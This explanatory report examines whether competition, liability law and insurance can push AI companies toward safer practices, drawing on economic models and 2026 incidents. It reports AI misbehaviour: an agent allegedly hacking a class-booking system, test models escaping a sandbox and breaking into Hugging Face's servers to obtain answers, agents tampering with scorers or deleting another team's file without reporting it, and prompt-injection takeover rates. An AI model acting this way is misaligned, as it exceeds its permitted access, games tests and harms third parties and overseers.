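# Can market competition alone drive the adoption of safer AI practices?

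## What would it mean for the market alone to make AI safer?

Market pressure for AI safety comes from customers, competitors and insurers who push AI companies to take precautions that no regulator requires. A bank might refuse a customer-service system whose maker cannot show test results, or an insurer might charge more to cover a firm whose AI system can move money without a human check. Supporters expect these self-interested decisions together to make AI safer sooner than legislation could. Critics answer that competition also rewards companies that sell first and at the lowest price, and that a company in a hurry can save time by testing less.

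Lawmakers have left much of AI unregulated. As of August 2026, the main AI-specific law from the US Congress dealt with the publication of intimate images without consent (Axios, *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026). California makes large AI companies report their risks and safeguards, but Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that the law caps penalties at $1 million even for an incident that kills more than 50 people. The European Union's AI Act goes further, though its rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply.

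### Developers, deployers and the people they can hurt

A developer trains AI models and sells access to them, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do. A deployer, such as a lender that screens applications with AI, builds a model into its own product or operations. Some companies are both. Customers have a contract with the developer or deployer. A third party has no contract with either but is harmed by the AI system.

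Axios reports a small example from Australia involving an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on websites and in accounts instead of only answering questions. A man asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and it allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped somebody else. The person who lost the place had no say in which agent the man used or how carefully its maker had tested it.

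An insurer promises to pay a firm's losses, or the claims others bring against the firm, in return for a premium. It therefore has a financial stake in how careful the firm is.

"Safer practices" here means the ordinary work of preventing and containing harm, all of which takes staff and time. Companies can test a system before release and monitor it afterwards. They can limit what an agent may do, for instance by capping its spending or requiring a person to approve each payment. They can prepare for incidents, so that someone can shut the system down, warn the people at risk and fix the cause.

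It also matters whom a precaution protects. Checking that a chatbot quotes the right prices protects the deployer's own customers. When engineers test a model with hacking skills, sealing it off mostly protects strangers, and customers may never learn whether the developer did it well.

### Three routes from competition to precaution

Buyers can choose the safer product, or make safeguards a condition of the contract. This only works if they can tell a safe product from an unsafe one and care enough about the difference to pay or wait for it. A large company can send questionnaires and demand audits, but someone downloading an app usually can't.

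Once a company offers a protection that buyers like, its competitors have a reason to copy it. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, give copyright as an example. In 2023 Microsoft promised to cover customers of its Copilot AI tools against copyright claims, and within months OpenAI and other companies were offering similar cover. Dattani and Kvist founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which develops standards, audits and risk models for AI insurance, and Trout consults for it, so all three gain if buyers come to expect insured AI. Their example shows competitors copying a protection, but it doesn't show whether any of them then built their models differently. The pledges did give sellers a reason to prevent copyright losses, by moving those losses from the customer to the seller. They also went to paying customers, who could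 have taken their business elsewhere.

Underwriting is how insurers decide whom to cover, on what conditions and at what price. Suppose that monitoring an AI agent costs a firm $50,000 a year, and that its insurer takes $80,000 off the annual premium of any firm that does it. The firm will monitor even if no law requires it. An insurer can also refuse cover. Refusal can hurt a firm because business customers routinely turn away suppliers who cannot prove they are insured, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. According to Trout and colleagues, a small AI vendor needs insurance to win a large customer, and it needs safeguards to get the insurance.

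Two old problems, moral hazard and adverse selection, can break that chain. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. For example, a deployer with a generous policy may stop checking its chatbot's answers. Adverse selection is the tendency of the riskiest buyers to be the keenest to buy insurance. An insurer that cannot identify them has to charge everyone more to cover their losses, which gives careful firms a reason to drop their insurance. Both problems shrink when the insurer can see what a firm does, but CSIS judges that AI insurers mostly cannot see which models their clients run, what the clients use them for, or whether the controls that clients describe exist.

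### What "alone" rules out

How much the market does "alone" depends on how much law stands behind it. The possibilities form a ladder:

1. *Contract law only.* A firm owes its customers what it promised them. A third party has no promise to enforce.
2. *Accident liability.* Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. On this rung courts can make a firm pay strangers as well as customers.
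3. *Compulsory insurance.* The law makes a firm carry cover before it may operate. One reason is that some firms are "judgment-proof": they have too few assets to pay for the harm they could cause, and so less reason to prevent it. Massachusetts imposed such a rule on motorists in 1927, and every other US state except New Hampshire eventually followed.
4. *Safety regulation.* A public authority decides in advance which precautions firms must take, or who may operate at all.

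"The market alone" means the first two rungs. Courts are part of government, but on both rungs the state only settles who owes money to whom after something has gone wrong, and no official tells a firm which tests to run. Compulsory insurance is different because it requires every firm to buy insurance, even if neither the firm nor its customers see any point in it.

The second rung can be strong or weak, depending on the liability rule. Under negligence, the victim has to show that the firm failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the victim only has to show that the firm's product or activity caused the harm. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that US courts will probably not hold AI makers strictly liable under current law, so long as judges regard the technology as useful to society. Victims would then have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards,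 which is hard while people still disagree about what reasonable care requires. Calo nonetheless thinks negligence law can push companies toward better testing, as it has in computer security. A contributor to Tech Policy Press favors strict liability, arguing that advanced AI should count among the activities American law treats as ultrahazardous. Under either rule, a court may have to divide the damages among the developer, the company that hosts the model, the deployer and the user.

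Insurance involves some government even on the lower rungs. American states license insurers, require them to hold reserves against future claims and rule on changes to the wording of their policies. The states do not generally decide which risks an insurer takes on, as CSIS notes, so private companies still choose the safeguards. But a firm that buys insurance relies on the state to make sure the insurer can pay.

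### A misled passenger and a hacked company

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to look for a bereavement fare. A chatbot there said passengers could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The airline's policy excluded claims after travel, and Moffatt could not get the refund. In the small-claims ruling *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages and C$812.02 in total. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The airline also cited terms in its tariff but never produced them.

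The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, which belongs to accident law. Yet Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling Moffatt a service, so the case sits close to the first rung. The case is about as favourable to market discipline as one can be, because Moffatt knew who was responsible, had a screenshot, and could fly with another airline next time. An Air Canada representative also wrote that the company had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The sum was tiny, though. Air Canada also never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, so the ruling is weak evidence about modern AI models in particular.

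Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and data, could not have protected itself from the July 2026 break-in by picking a more careful supplier. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that some of its models, during a test of their hacking ability, had escaped an isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face's servers to get the answers to the test. OpenAI had run the test without the filters that normally stop its models from attempting high-risk hacking, because it wanted to measure their full ability. The two companies were on good terms, but no contract between them covered the test.

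Hugging Face could have sued under accident law but chose not to. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for a full record of what the models had done and for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences. Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, reported on 27 July that OpenAI had agreed to neither. Novak (2026), in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, recounts that when an interviewer asked Delangue four days later whether he would sue, he replied, "We don't want to," and added that a startup of about 200 people did not necessarily have the legal resources or the will.

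In September a New York non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI, accusing it of "externalizing the harms" of unsafe decisions (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants a court order, not damages, and OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). A Californian law of 2025 prevents OpenAI and other companies from arguing that the AI acted on its own, a defence much like the one Air Canada had tried.

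California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then sued OpenAI in November under the state's public nuisance law. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to change OpenAI's practices and take away its profits from the risky practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. According to *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent* (Farrell, 2026), Bonta expects such attacks to become larger and more frequent without external pressure. The suit is hard to place on the ladder because it relies on no AI safety rule, but a court order that dictated how OpenAI tests its models would work much like regulation.

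OpenAI changed some practices before either suit. In its first statement, it described strict new controls on its infrastructure, imposed "at the cost of research velocity". Worry about customers, fear of lawsuits or new laws, or alarm inside the company could have led to these changes, and the episode is not enough to tell which did.

A cost like Hugging Face's is an externality because it falls on people other than the firm that causes it and the firm's customers. A hypothetical example shows why the second rung matters so much here. Suppose a precaution costs a developer $1 million and prevents $3 million of expected harm, of which $0.5 million would fall on customers and $2.5 million on third parties. If the developer has to compensate only its customers, the precaution saves it $0.5 million, and it will not spend the $1 million. Now suppose accident law makes the developer pay a share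 *q* of the third parties' losses. The saving becomes 0.5 + 2.5*q* million dollars, which exceeds $1 million once *q* is above one fifth. That share depends on whether victims find out who hurt them, decide to sue, and win.

JAMS's *AI-on-AI Incidents* gives two reasons to expect a low share in cases like Hugging Face's. Only a few engineers may understand the chain of causes, and the company that knows most has a strong incentive to describe its own conduct favorably. JAMS sells mediation, so it benefits if courts look like a poor fit, but both difficulties are real for a plaintiff.

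### Where the main positions differ

Those who make the mildest case for markets treat insurance, audits, purchasing decisions and investors' checks as a complement to regulation, and do not claim that these could protect the public by themselves. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman also give markets a role, because government adapts slowly, but hold that some things can only be done by government. They write for Fathom, a non-profit that takes no money from AI developers.

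Trout and colleagues are the most hopeful. They see insurance as the fast route because insurers profit from judging risk accurately and can revise their requirements sooner than a legislature can. But even they want policymakers to assign liability more clearly, which places them on the second rung. They also concede that nobody yet has good risk models for the most advanced AI systems, and AIUC's business is to supply such models.

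Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers will reduce many of the most significant AI risks. Companies do not have to report most AI incidents, so insurers lack the data to set prices. Few insurers employ people who could inspect an AI system, and an insurer that asks too many questions may lose the client to one that asks fewer, as has happened in cyber insurance.

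## When does competition reward safety, and when does it punish it?

Suppose a safeguard costs an AI company $2 million a year and prevents $5 million of expected harm, meaning the average yearly loss once one weights each possible accident by its probability. Society gains $3 million a year if the company buys the safeguard. The company itself may gain or lose, depending on who would have suffered the harm and whether those people can make the company feel it. Here are four cases, leaving out reputation and assuming that customers do not sue:

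| Who would suffer the harm | What preventing it is worth to the company | Does the company buy? |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who can see what the safeguard does | Up to $5 million in higher prices | Yes |
| Customers who cannot see it | Nothing | No |
| Third parties who always win full compensation | $5 million in avoided claims | Yes |
| Third parties who recover a fifth of their losses | $1 million in avoided claims | No |

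When competition doesn't reward a safeguard, a company that buys it anyway has to charge more or earn less than its competitors.

### Buyers who can see the risk

Customers who understand a risk look beyond the sticker price. They add the losses they expect to suffer, so a product that costs them $2 million less but exposes them to $5 million more in losses is a bad deal. Economists write this "full price" as

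full price = *c* + *s* + *r*(*s*) × *L*

where *c* is the cost of making one unit of the product, *s* is what the firm spends on its safety, *r*(*s*) is the chance of an accident, which falls as *s* rises, and *L* is the customer's loss if the accident happens. Competing firms attract customers by offering the lowest full price. They therefore keep adding safety for as long as another dollar of it prevents more than a dollar of expected loss. That is where society would want them to stop too, and nobody had to sue anyone to get there.

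In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) conclude that making manufacturers liable to their own customers often adds little. Buyers already avoid products they think are dangerous, or pay less for them, and problems with widely sold products such as cars and drugs tend to attract attention. Studies of several widely sold products found no measurable gain in safety from such liability, and for every dollar that reaches a victim, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal costs. But cars and drugs also have to meet safety regulations, which Polinsky and Shavell cite alongside market forces as a reason liability adds little, so their evidence cannot show that pressure from customers would have been enough without regulation.

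### When quality is hidden

Many buyers cannot check a product's safety for themselves. *The Market for "Lemons"*, George Akerlof's 1970 article on used cars, explains how this kind of ignorance can drive good products out of a market. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one offer the price of an average car. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so the average car on sale gets worse and buyers lower their offers. Similarly, customers won't pay extra for an AI safeguard they cannot see, because a company without it could claim to have it too.

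Reputation can repair this if customers eventually find out. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler (1981) and Carl Shapiro (1983) worked out when a firm will keep up a quality that buyers cannot check in advance. It has to earn enough from repeat business that losing its customers would hurt. Suppose the company charges for the $2 million safeguard but secretly leaves it out, and that customers discover this after *T* years and leave for good. Honesty is the better policy if the company's yearly profit, after paying for the safeguard, is at least

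2 × ((1 + *i*)^*T* − 1) million dollars

where *i* is the yearly rate at which the company discounts future income. At a rate of 10 percent, a company that customers would catch within a year needs a profit of only $0.2 million to stay honest. If discovery takes five years, it needs $1.2 million. A startup desperate for cash, which discounts the future at 50 percent a year, would need about $13 million.

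Price competition can undermine reputation, because a firm that earns nothing above its costs loses nothing when its customers leave. Klein and Leffler's answer was that customers learn to distrust prices that are too low to support honest work. Later models are less reassuring. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, surveys this literature and reports that reputation protects quality less well as the number of firms grows or their products become more alike. (AIUC, the AI insurance company to which Trout has ties, did not fund the article.)

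Another weakness of a reputation shared by a whole industry is that each firm can skimp on safety and still benefit from the others' good name. Trout expects AI developers to face this problem with severe accidents. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 caused a backlash against every American nuclear operator, and a similar AI disaster could hurt careful developers along with careless ones.

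### Harm to people who are not customers

Trout calls an accident that hurts a customer a "product accident" and one that hurts a third party a "non-product accident." Trout also separates small, frequent accidents from rare ones that cost more than $100 million. A chatbot whose bad advice loses its user a little money causes a small product accident. A coding agent that puts a bug into a core technology platform and shuts down its customers' systems causes a large one. For a large non-product accident, Trout imagines a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it. The Hugging Face break-in the following year resembled this on a smaller scale.

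The distinction between customers and third parties matters because third parties can't respond to harm by buying less from the firm. Polinsky and Shavell have doubts about making firms liable to customers, but they find a stronger case for making firms pay third parties. They give the example of fishermen after an oil spill, who cannot punish the oil company by taking their business elsewhere.

If a $2 million safeguard would prevent $5 million in harm to third parties, and courts always make the company compensate victims in full, the company saves money by buying it. Its competitors would owe the same amount for the same harm, so buying the safeguard does not put the company at a disadvantage. If victims recover only a fifth of their losses, the company would be spending $2 million to save $1 million. The safeguard saves the company money only if victims recover more than 40 percent of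 their losses.

For some AI harms, the recovery rate will be close to zero. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) doubts that AI-generated misinformation or election interference would give rise to a legal claim. Weil also thinks it would not be feasible to hold a developer liable for publishing technical details that help its rivals catch up and push everyone to hurry. These concessions are more credible because Weil wants liability to be the centerpiece of AI governance.

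The liability rule can change whether a company buys a safeguard, even when victims recover little of their losses. Suppose third parties suffer $11 million of expected harm a year without the safeguard and $6 million with it, and recover a fifth of their losses in either case. Under strict liability, the company pays $2.2 million in claims without the safeguard, or $3.2 million with it ($1.2 million in claims plus $2 million for the safeguard), so it doesn't buy. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If courts count the safeguard as reasonable care, the company can spend $2 million to avoid $2.2 million in claims, so it buys.

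*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) derived this advantage of negligence for firms that cannot pay their debts in full, and the same logic applies to firms that victims often fail to catch. But negligence has this advantage only if a court can tell afterwards what reasonable care would have been, which people still dispute for AI.

### Firms that cannot pay

A firm takes too little care when its victims cannot catch it or when it cannot pay them. Economists long used the same terms for both problems, but Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, propose distinguishing them. The remedies differ because forcing a firm to hold more money does not help victims who never find out that it hurt them.

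A different safeguard might also cost $2 million a year but halve a 1 percent yearly chance of a $10 billion loss to third parties. It would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year, or 25 times its cost. But if the firm has only $200 million in assets, it cannot lose more than that, so reducing the chance of disaster by half a percentage point saves it an average of $1 million a year. It would not spend $2 million to do so, even if courts awarded the victims full damages. The firm would need $400 million in assets for the safeguard to pay for itself.

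Shavell's general rule is that a firm treats any liability above its assets as a penalty equal to its assets. His example is an electric utility with $100 million considering a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The utility may spend too little on safety once the plant is running. It may also build a plant that it would never have built if it had to pay for the full damage. Similarly, a thinly funded AI startup could release a dangerous product that it would have held back if it had to pay for all the harm.

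People and firms with few assets also have less reason to buy liability insurance. Someone with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends 70 percent of the premium on losses he would never have had to pay. For the firm with $200 million facing a $10 billion loss, that share is 98 percent. In Shavell's model of strict liability, firms that dislike risk buy full cover once their assets pass a certain level, and they take the right amount of care if insurers can observe that care and adjust the premium. If insurers can't observe it, the firms that insure buy only partial cover and generally take too little care. A firm that cares only about its average profit never buys insurance against losses larger than its assets. So the firms that most need an insurer's discipline may be the ones that don't buy insurance.

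Owners can also choose to be judgment-proof. Che and Spier study firms that arrange their debts and other financing so that little is left for accident victims. They open with New York City in the 1990s, when taxi and livery-car accidents rose by 41 percent and many victims, often bystanders, could not collect what courts had awarded them.

However, precautions are a little cheaper for a firm close to ruin, because the money it spends on them would have been lost in bankruptcy anyway. Trout credits this point to the economist T. Randolph Beard and notes that the effect is small when disasters are rare. In the example, it is worth about $10,000 a year against a cost of $2 million.

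In 2025, Trout examined which AI developers would be judgment-proof, or unable to pay the damages they owed, if they faced a liability of $20 billion. That is roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each have paid it. Many startups could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic's ability to pay would have depended on whether investors gave them more money. Trout concluded, with some surprise, that other problems matter more than this one for the largest developers. But that conclusion depends on the $20 billion figure. AI experts also worry about disasters that would cost far more, and any company would be judgment-proof if the loss were large enough.

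### Firms that are short of money

Owners of a bankrupt firm lose its future profits as well as its assets. Suppose the firm with $200 million in assets also expects future profits worth $600 million today. It now has $800 million to lose, so halving a 1 percent chance of ruin is worth $4 million a year, and it buys the $2 million safeguard after all.

But running out of cash can also ruin a firm. If spending the $2 million raises that risk by more than a quarter of a percentage point, the safeguard is no longer worthwhile, because a quarter of a percent of $800 million is the firm's entire $2 million gain. Trout draws this idea from a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which a firm that mostly fears lawsuits may take more care than society needs, while a firm that mostly fears weak profits takes even less care than its limited assets alone would predict.

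Evidence from older industries supports the same conclusion. Trout cites Nancy Rose's 1990 study of airlines and Randall Filer and Devra Golbe's 2003 study of workplace safety as evidence that firms with thin operating margins have less safe products or more injured workers. Trout concedes that the pattern has several possible explanations. Managers may be taking risks to keep the firm alive, or they may be unable to borrow money for maintenance and training. Which explanation is right hardly matters for AI, since a startup that is burning through its investors' money could have either problem. The effect may differ in size for AI, though, because AI developers are often unsure which precautions work, while an airline that delays maintenance is saving money on a known precaution.

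### Does adding competitors help?

In the simplest models, the number of competitors doesn't affect how much precaution a firm takes, because each firm weighs the same cost of precaution against the same expected loss. More realistic models give mixed results. Trout's account of them relies largely on reviews by Andrew Daughety and Jennifer Reinganum.

More intense competition can make firms more careful when their products are close substitutes. If customers see two chatbots as nearly interchangeable, a small advantage in safety can win over many of them, and firms may spend more on safety than it is worth. If each chatbot has its own loyal users, the firms behave more like monopolists and can spend less on safety without losing much business.

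More competition can reduce care when safety is a fixed cost. Suppose the first safeguard costs $2 million a year however many customers a company has. If one company serves the whole market, its customers gain $5 million. If two companies split the market, each company's customers gain $2.5 million, and both companies buy the safeguard. With three companies, the gain per company falls to about $1.7 million, which is less than the safeguard costs, so none buys it.

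The three could share one safeguard and come out ahead, but rivals can use safety ideas without paying once they are public, and a company cannot win customers with a feature that everyone has. Weil therefore calls safety research a public good, and says that liability does little to correct the shortage of it. Some safety research is still worth a company's money. For instance, developers have put a lot of effort into training models on people's ratings of their answers. Trout expects a bigger shortfall in exploratory research, where the costs come early and the results spread easily.

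Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, applies this kind of model to the AI supply chain. One developer sells access to an AI model, and several deployers build competing products on it. In Tsoy's example, the deployers are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice. The deployers bear the cost of such mistakes, and both they and the developer can pay for more safety training. Competing deployers invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's combined profit, because each hopes to take business from the others.

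Deployers can invest more in safety than would maximize combined profits and consumer benefits. This happens when *γ*²(*m* − 1) + *γ* is greater than 2, where *m* is the number of deployers and *γ* runs from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. Three deployers are enough if *γ* is 0.8, but it takes eight if *γ* is 0.5. Tsoy's measure of welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do directly to consumers, so this result does not mean that AI would be too safe. When there are few deployers, adding more can also lower total spending on safety, because each one earns less.

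The developer is in a worse position because it collects only part of what its safety work is worth. Safer training would help every deployer at once, and together they might be willing to pay for it, but each deployer negotiates its own fee. As a result, the developer may do too little. Tsoy assumes that accidents cost the developer nothing directly, but finds similar results when the developer is liable. Tsoy's model covers errors that more training data can reduce and excludes catastrophes.

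Evidence on how market structure affects harm to third parties is limited. Trout cites a 1986 study by Stephen Farber and Robert Martin in which industries with fewer, larger firms invested more in pollution control, but also cites later work that contradicts it.

### Races

In a race for one large prize, precautions cost money and also slow a team down. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The enmity between teams, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

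Suppose that no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams settle on a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. Halving the enmity brings the risk down to zero for two teams and 60 percent for five.

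If each of the two teams in the first example learns its own capability, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more to winning than cutting corners does. The winner is then more likely to be a strong team that had no need to take risks.

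The earlier model has no customers or courts, and it gives no extra reward for second place. More recent models add some of what it omits. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and finds that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts the balance toward speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, companies keep racing even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. In the same 2026 model, a company that can convincingly commit to caution gives its rivals a reason to slow down too.

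Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. In their model, each firm continually chooses how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. The firms race when the danger is low and restrain themselves when it is high, and at levels in between either outcome can be self-sustaining.

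The risk of disaster may have to be very high before holding back pays. In the simplest version of the model, the risk is constant whenever AI outruns safety research, and holding back together pays better than racing together only if that risk exceeds the profit growth the firms give up. Suppose racing would make both firms' profits grow by 30 percent a year, and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. Keeping to its pace would cut their growth by 15 percentage points, so the risk would have to exceed about 15 percent a year. A much smaller risk could be intolerable to everyone else, but these firms consider only their own lost profits.

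Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a longer lead before its rival notices. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information is dangerous. The results differ because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose a safety level once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can keep watching and responding to each other. AI developers release one model after another, so Fudenberg and Koh's setup looks closer to reality.

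*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race among three AI developers. When they race, they get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the pace that was best for the three of them jointly, they would take 69 months and the risk would be about 4 percent. These figures are not forecasts, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and tuned the model so that racing developers would reproduce them.

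The model is more useful for separating two motives for racing. Developers hurry because they want to win and because each bears only part of the danger that its own speed creates. Averaged over both orders of removing these motives, wanting to win accounts for 65 percent of the extra risk from racing, or 44 percent if the starting chance of catastrophe is 25 percent. Making each developer answer for all the danger it adds would therefore remove only part of the extra risk. Ordinary safety work also has limits in this model. Requiring every developer to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, five times the assumed level, would reduce the risk only from 75 to 54 percent.

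Competition can speed up AI deployment or slow it down. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a first-mover advantage can make firms deploy AI too early, and that this becomes more likely as their technologies grow more alike. But a firm may also wait so that it can learn from its rivals' mistakes at no cost to itself.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI?

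The prediction that competition rewards safety fits everyday errors best. A chatbot that invents facts annoys the people who pay for it, and customers can compare published error rates. Trout expects competition to push developers hard to fix such errors, because unreliable answers keep AI out of high-stakes work and the company that fixed them would gain a large advantage. This works only if customers notice the difference, have another supplier to go to, and care enough to switch. Whether actual AI buyers meet these conditions is an empirical question.

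The prediction weakens when a fault takes years to surface. Most consumers know little about how AI companies use their data, and a business that installs AI throughout its operations may struggle to foresee the consequences. Reputation can still protect these customers if the seller has steady profits and expects to be in business when the fault is discovered. An established software company may meet those conditions better than a startup that has to impress investors by the end of the year.

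When AI harms third parties, a company's incentive to prevent the harm depends largely on whether the victims can identify the company and recover their losses from it. A large bank whose AI agent empties a stranger's account is easy to identify and can pay. If a small vendor's agent causes the same loss at a thousand companies at once, the vendor may go bankrupt before it has paid them all. The incentive is weaker still if nobody can tell whose agent caused the loss.

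The racing models apply when being first brings a lasting advantage and a precaution delays the developer. Requiring a person to approve an agent's payments barely slows work on the next model, but testing that model for two more months before release would delay it, as would moving researchers from new capabilities to rare dangers that customers have never seen. AI researchers think such work gets too little attention. In a survey that Trout cites, 70 percent of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority, and they were more likely to answer "much more" when the examples of such research left out everyday problems like biased decisions.

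## Do buyers of AI pay for safety?

Buyers found it easier to tell safer AI models from riskier ones in late 2026, when testing firms published comparisons of the leading models. It is much harder to find out whether buyers act on those comparisons.

### What buyers can see

Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI models for safety and security, put its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* online on December 1, 2026. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work or by doing something they plainly should not to reach a goal. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

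On average across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. The wide gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7 can help a buyer choose between them, but the order among the leaders is less certain. Claude Opus 5.5 also cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, with an error range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

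The ranking also changes with the test. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated more often than OpenAI's best models, but two of the Gemini 4 models did best against prompt injection attacks, in which someone hides instructions in material an agent will read, such as a web page, to take control of the agent. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a series of 15 attacks had a 2.3 percent chance of compromising Gemini 4 Argon and a 94.3 percent chance of compromising Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

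Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train their models on them, but this also makes it harder for buyers to judge whether the scenarios resemble the work they have in mind. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it stands to gain if safety scores start to matter in the market. Its co-founder Zico Kolter told reporters that he hopes for a "race to the top".

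Users' experience of a model can differ from its scores. Ten days after GPT-6.2 Astra came out, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reported that feedback was mostly negative. The model was bad at working out what people wanted, often did more than they had asked for, and seemed very good at pleasing an AI grader. This seems inconsistent with the model having the lowest cheating rate. It may behave well in Gray Swan's 25 scenarios and worse elsewhere, or people with complaints may be more likely to post. A buyer reading both sources would not know which to believe.

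Another published comparison measures how often AI models guess. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models on performance and price, asks each model 3,000 factual questions without tools such as web search. Among the questions that the model fails to answer correctly, it counts how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it did not know. The company's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, and its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

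A model with a low rate may still know less than one with a higher rate. Out of 100 questions, Argon gets 48 right and about 2 wrong, and declines the other 50. Carbon gets 58 right and about 5 wrong. Carbon is therefore the better choice unless a wrong answer harms the buyer roughly four times as much as a right answer helps. A marketing department might pick Carbon, while a hospital pharmacy might pick Argon. The test also doesn't measure how models perform when connected to a search engine or a company's own documents, which is how many companies use them. A model that guesses when it has only its memory may do better when it can look things up.

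### Reliability and the protection of strangers

The published figures cover failures that hurt different people:

| What goes wrong | A low rate | A high rate | Who mostly suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model guesses at a fact it does not know | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | GPT-6.2 Astra, 59% | The buyer |
| The agent cheats on a task | GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8% | The buyer, sometimes others |
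| Hidden instructions take over the agent within 15 attacks | Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3% | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 94.3% | The buyer, and people whose data the agent can reach |
| One attempt gets past the safeguards on chemical weapons | GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.4% | Gemini 4 Neon, 5.7% | Strangers |

A selfish buyer has good reason to care about the first row and almost none to care about the last. An accounting firm gains nothing from a model that is better at refusing to help with chemical weapons, and it may lose a little if the safeguards sometimes block harmless questions.

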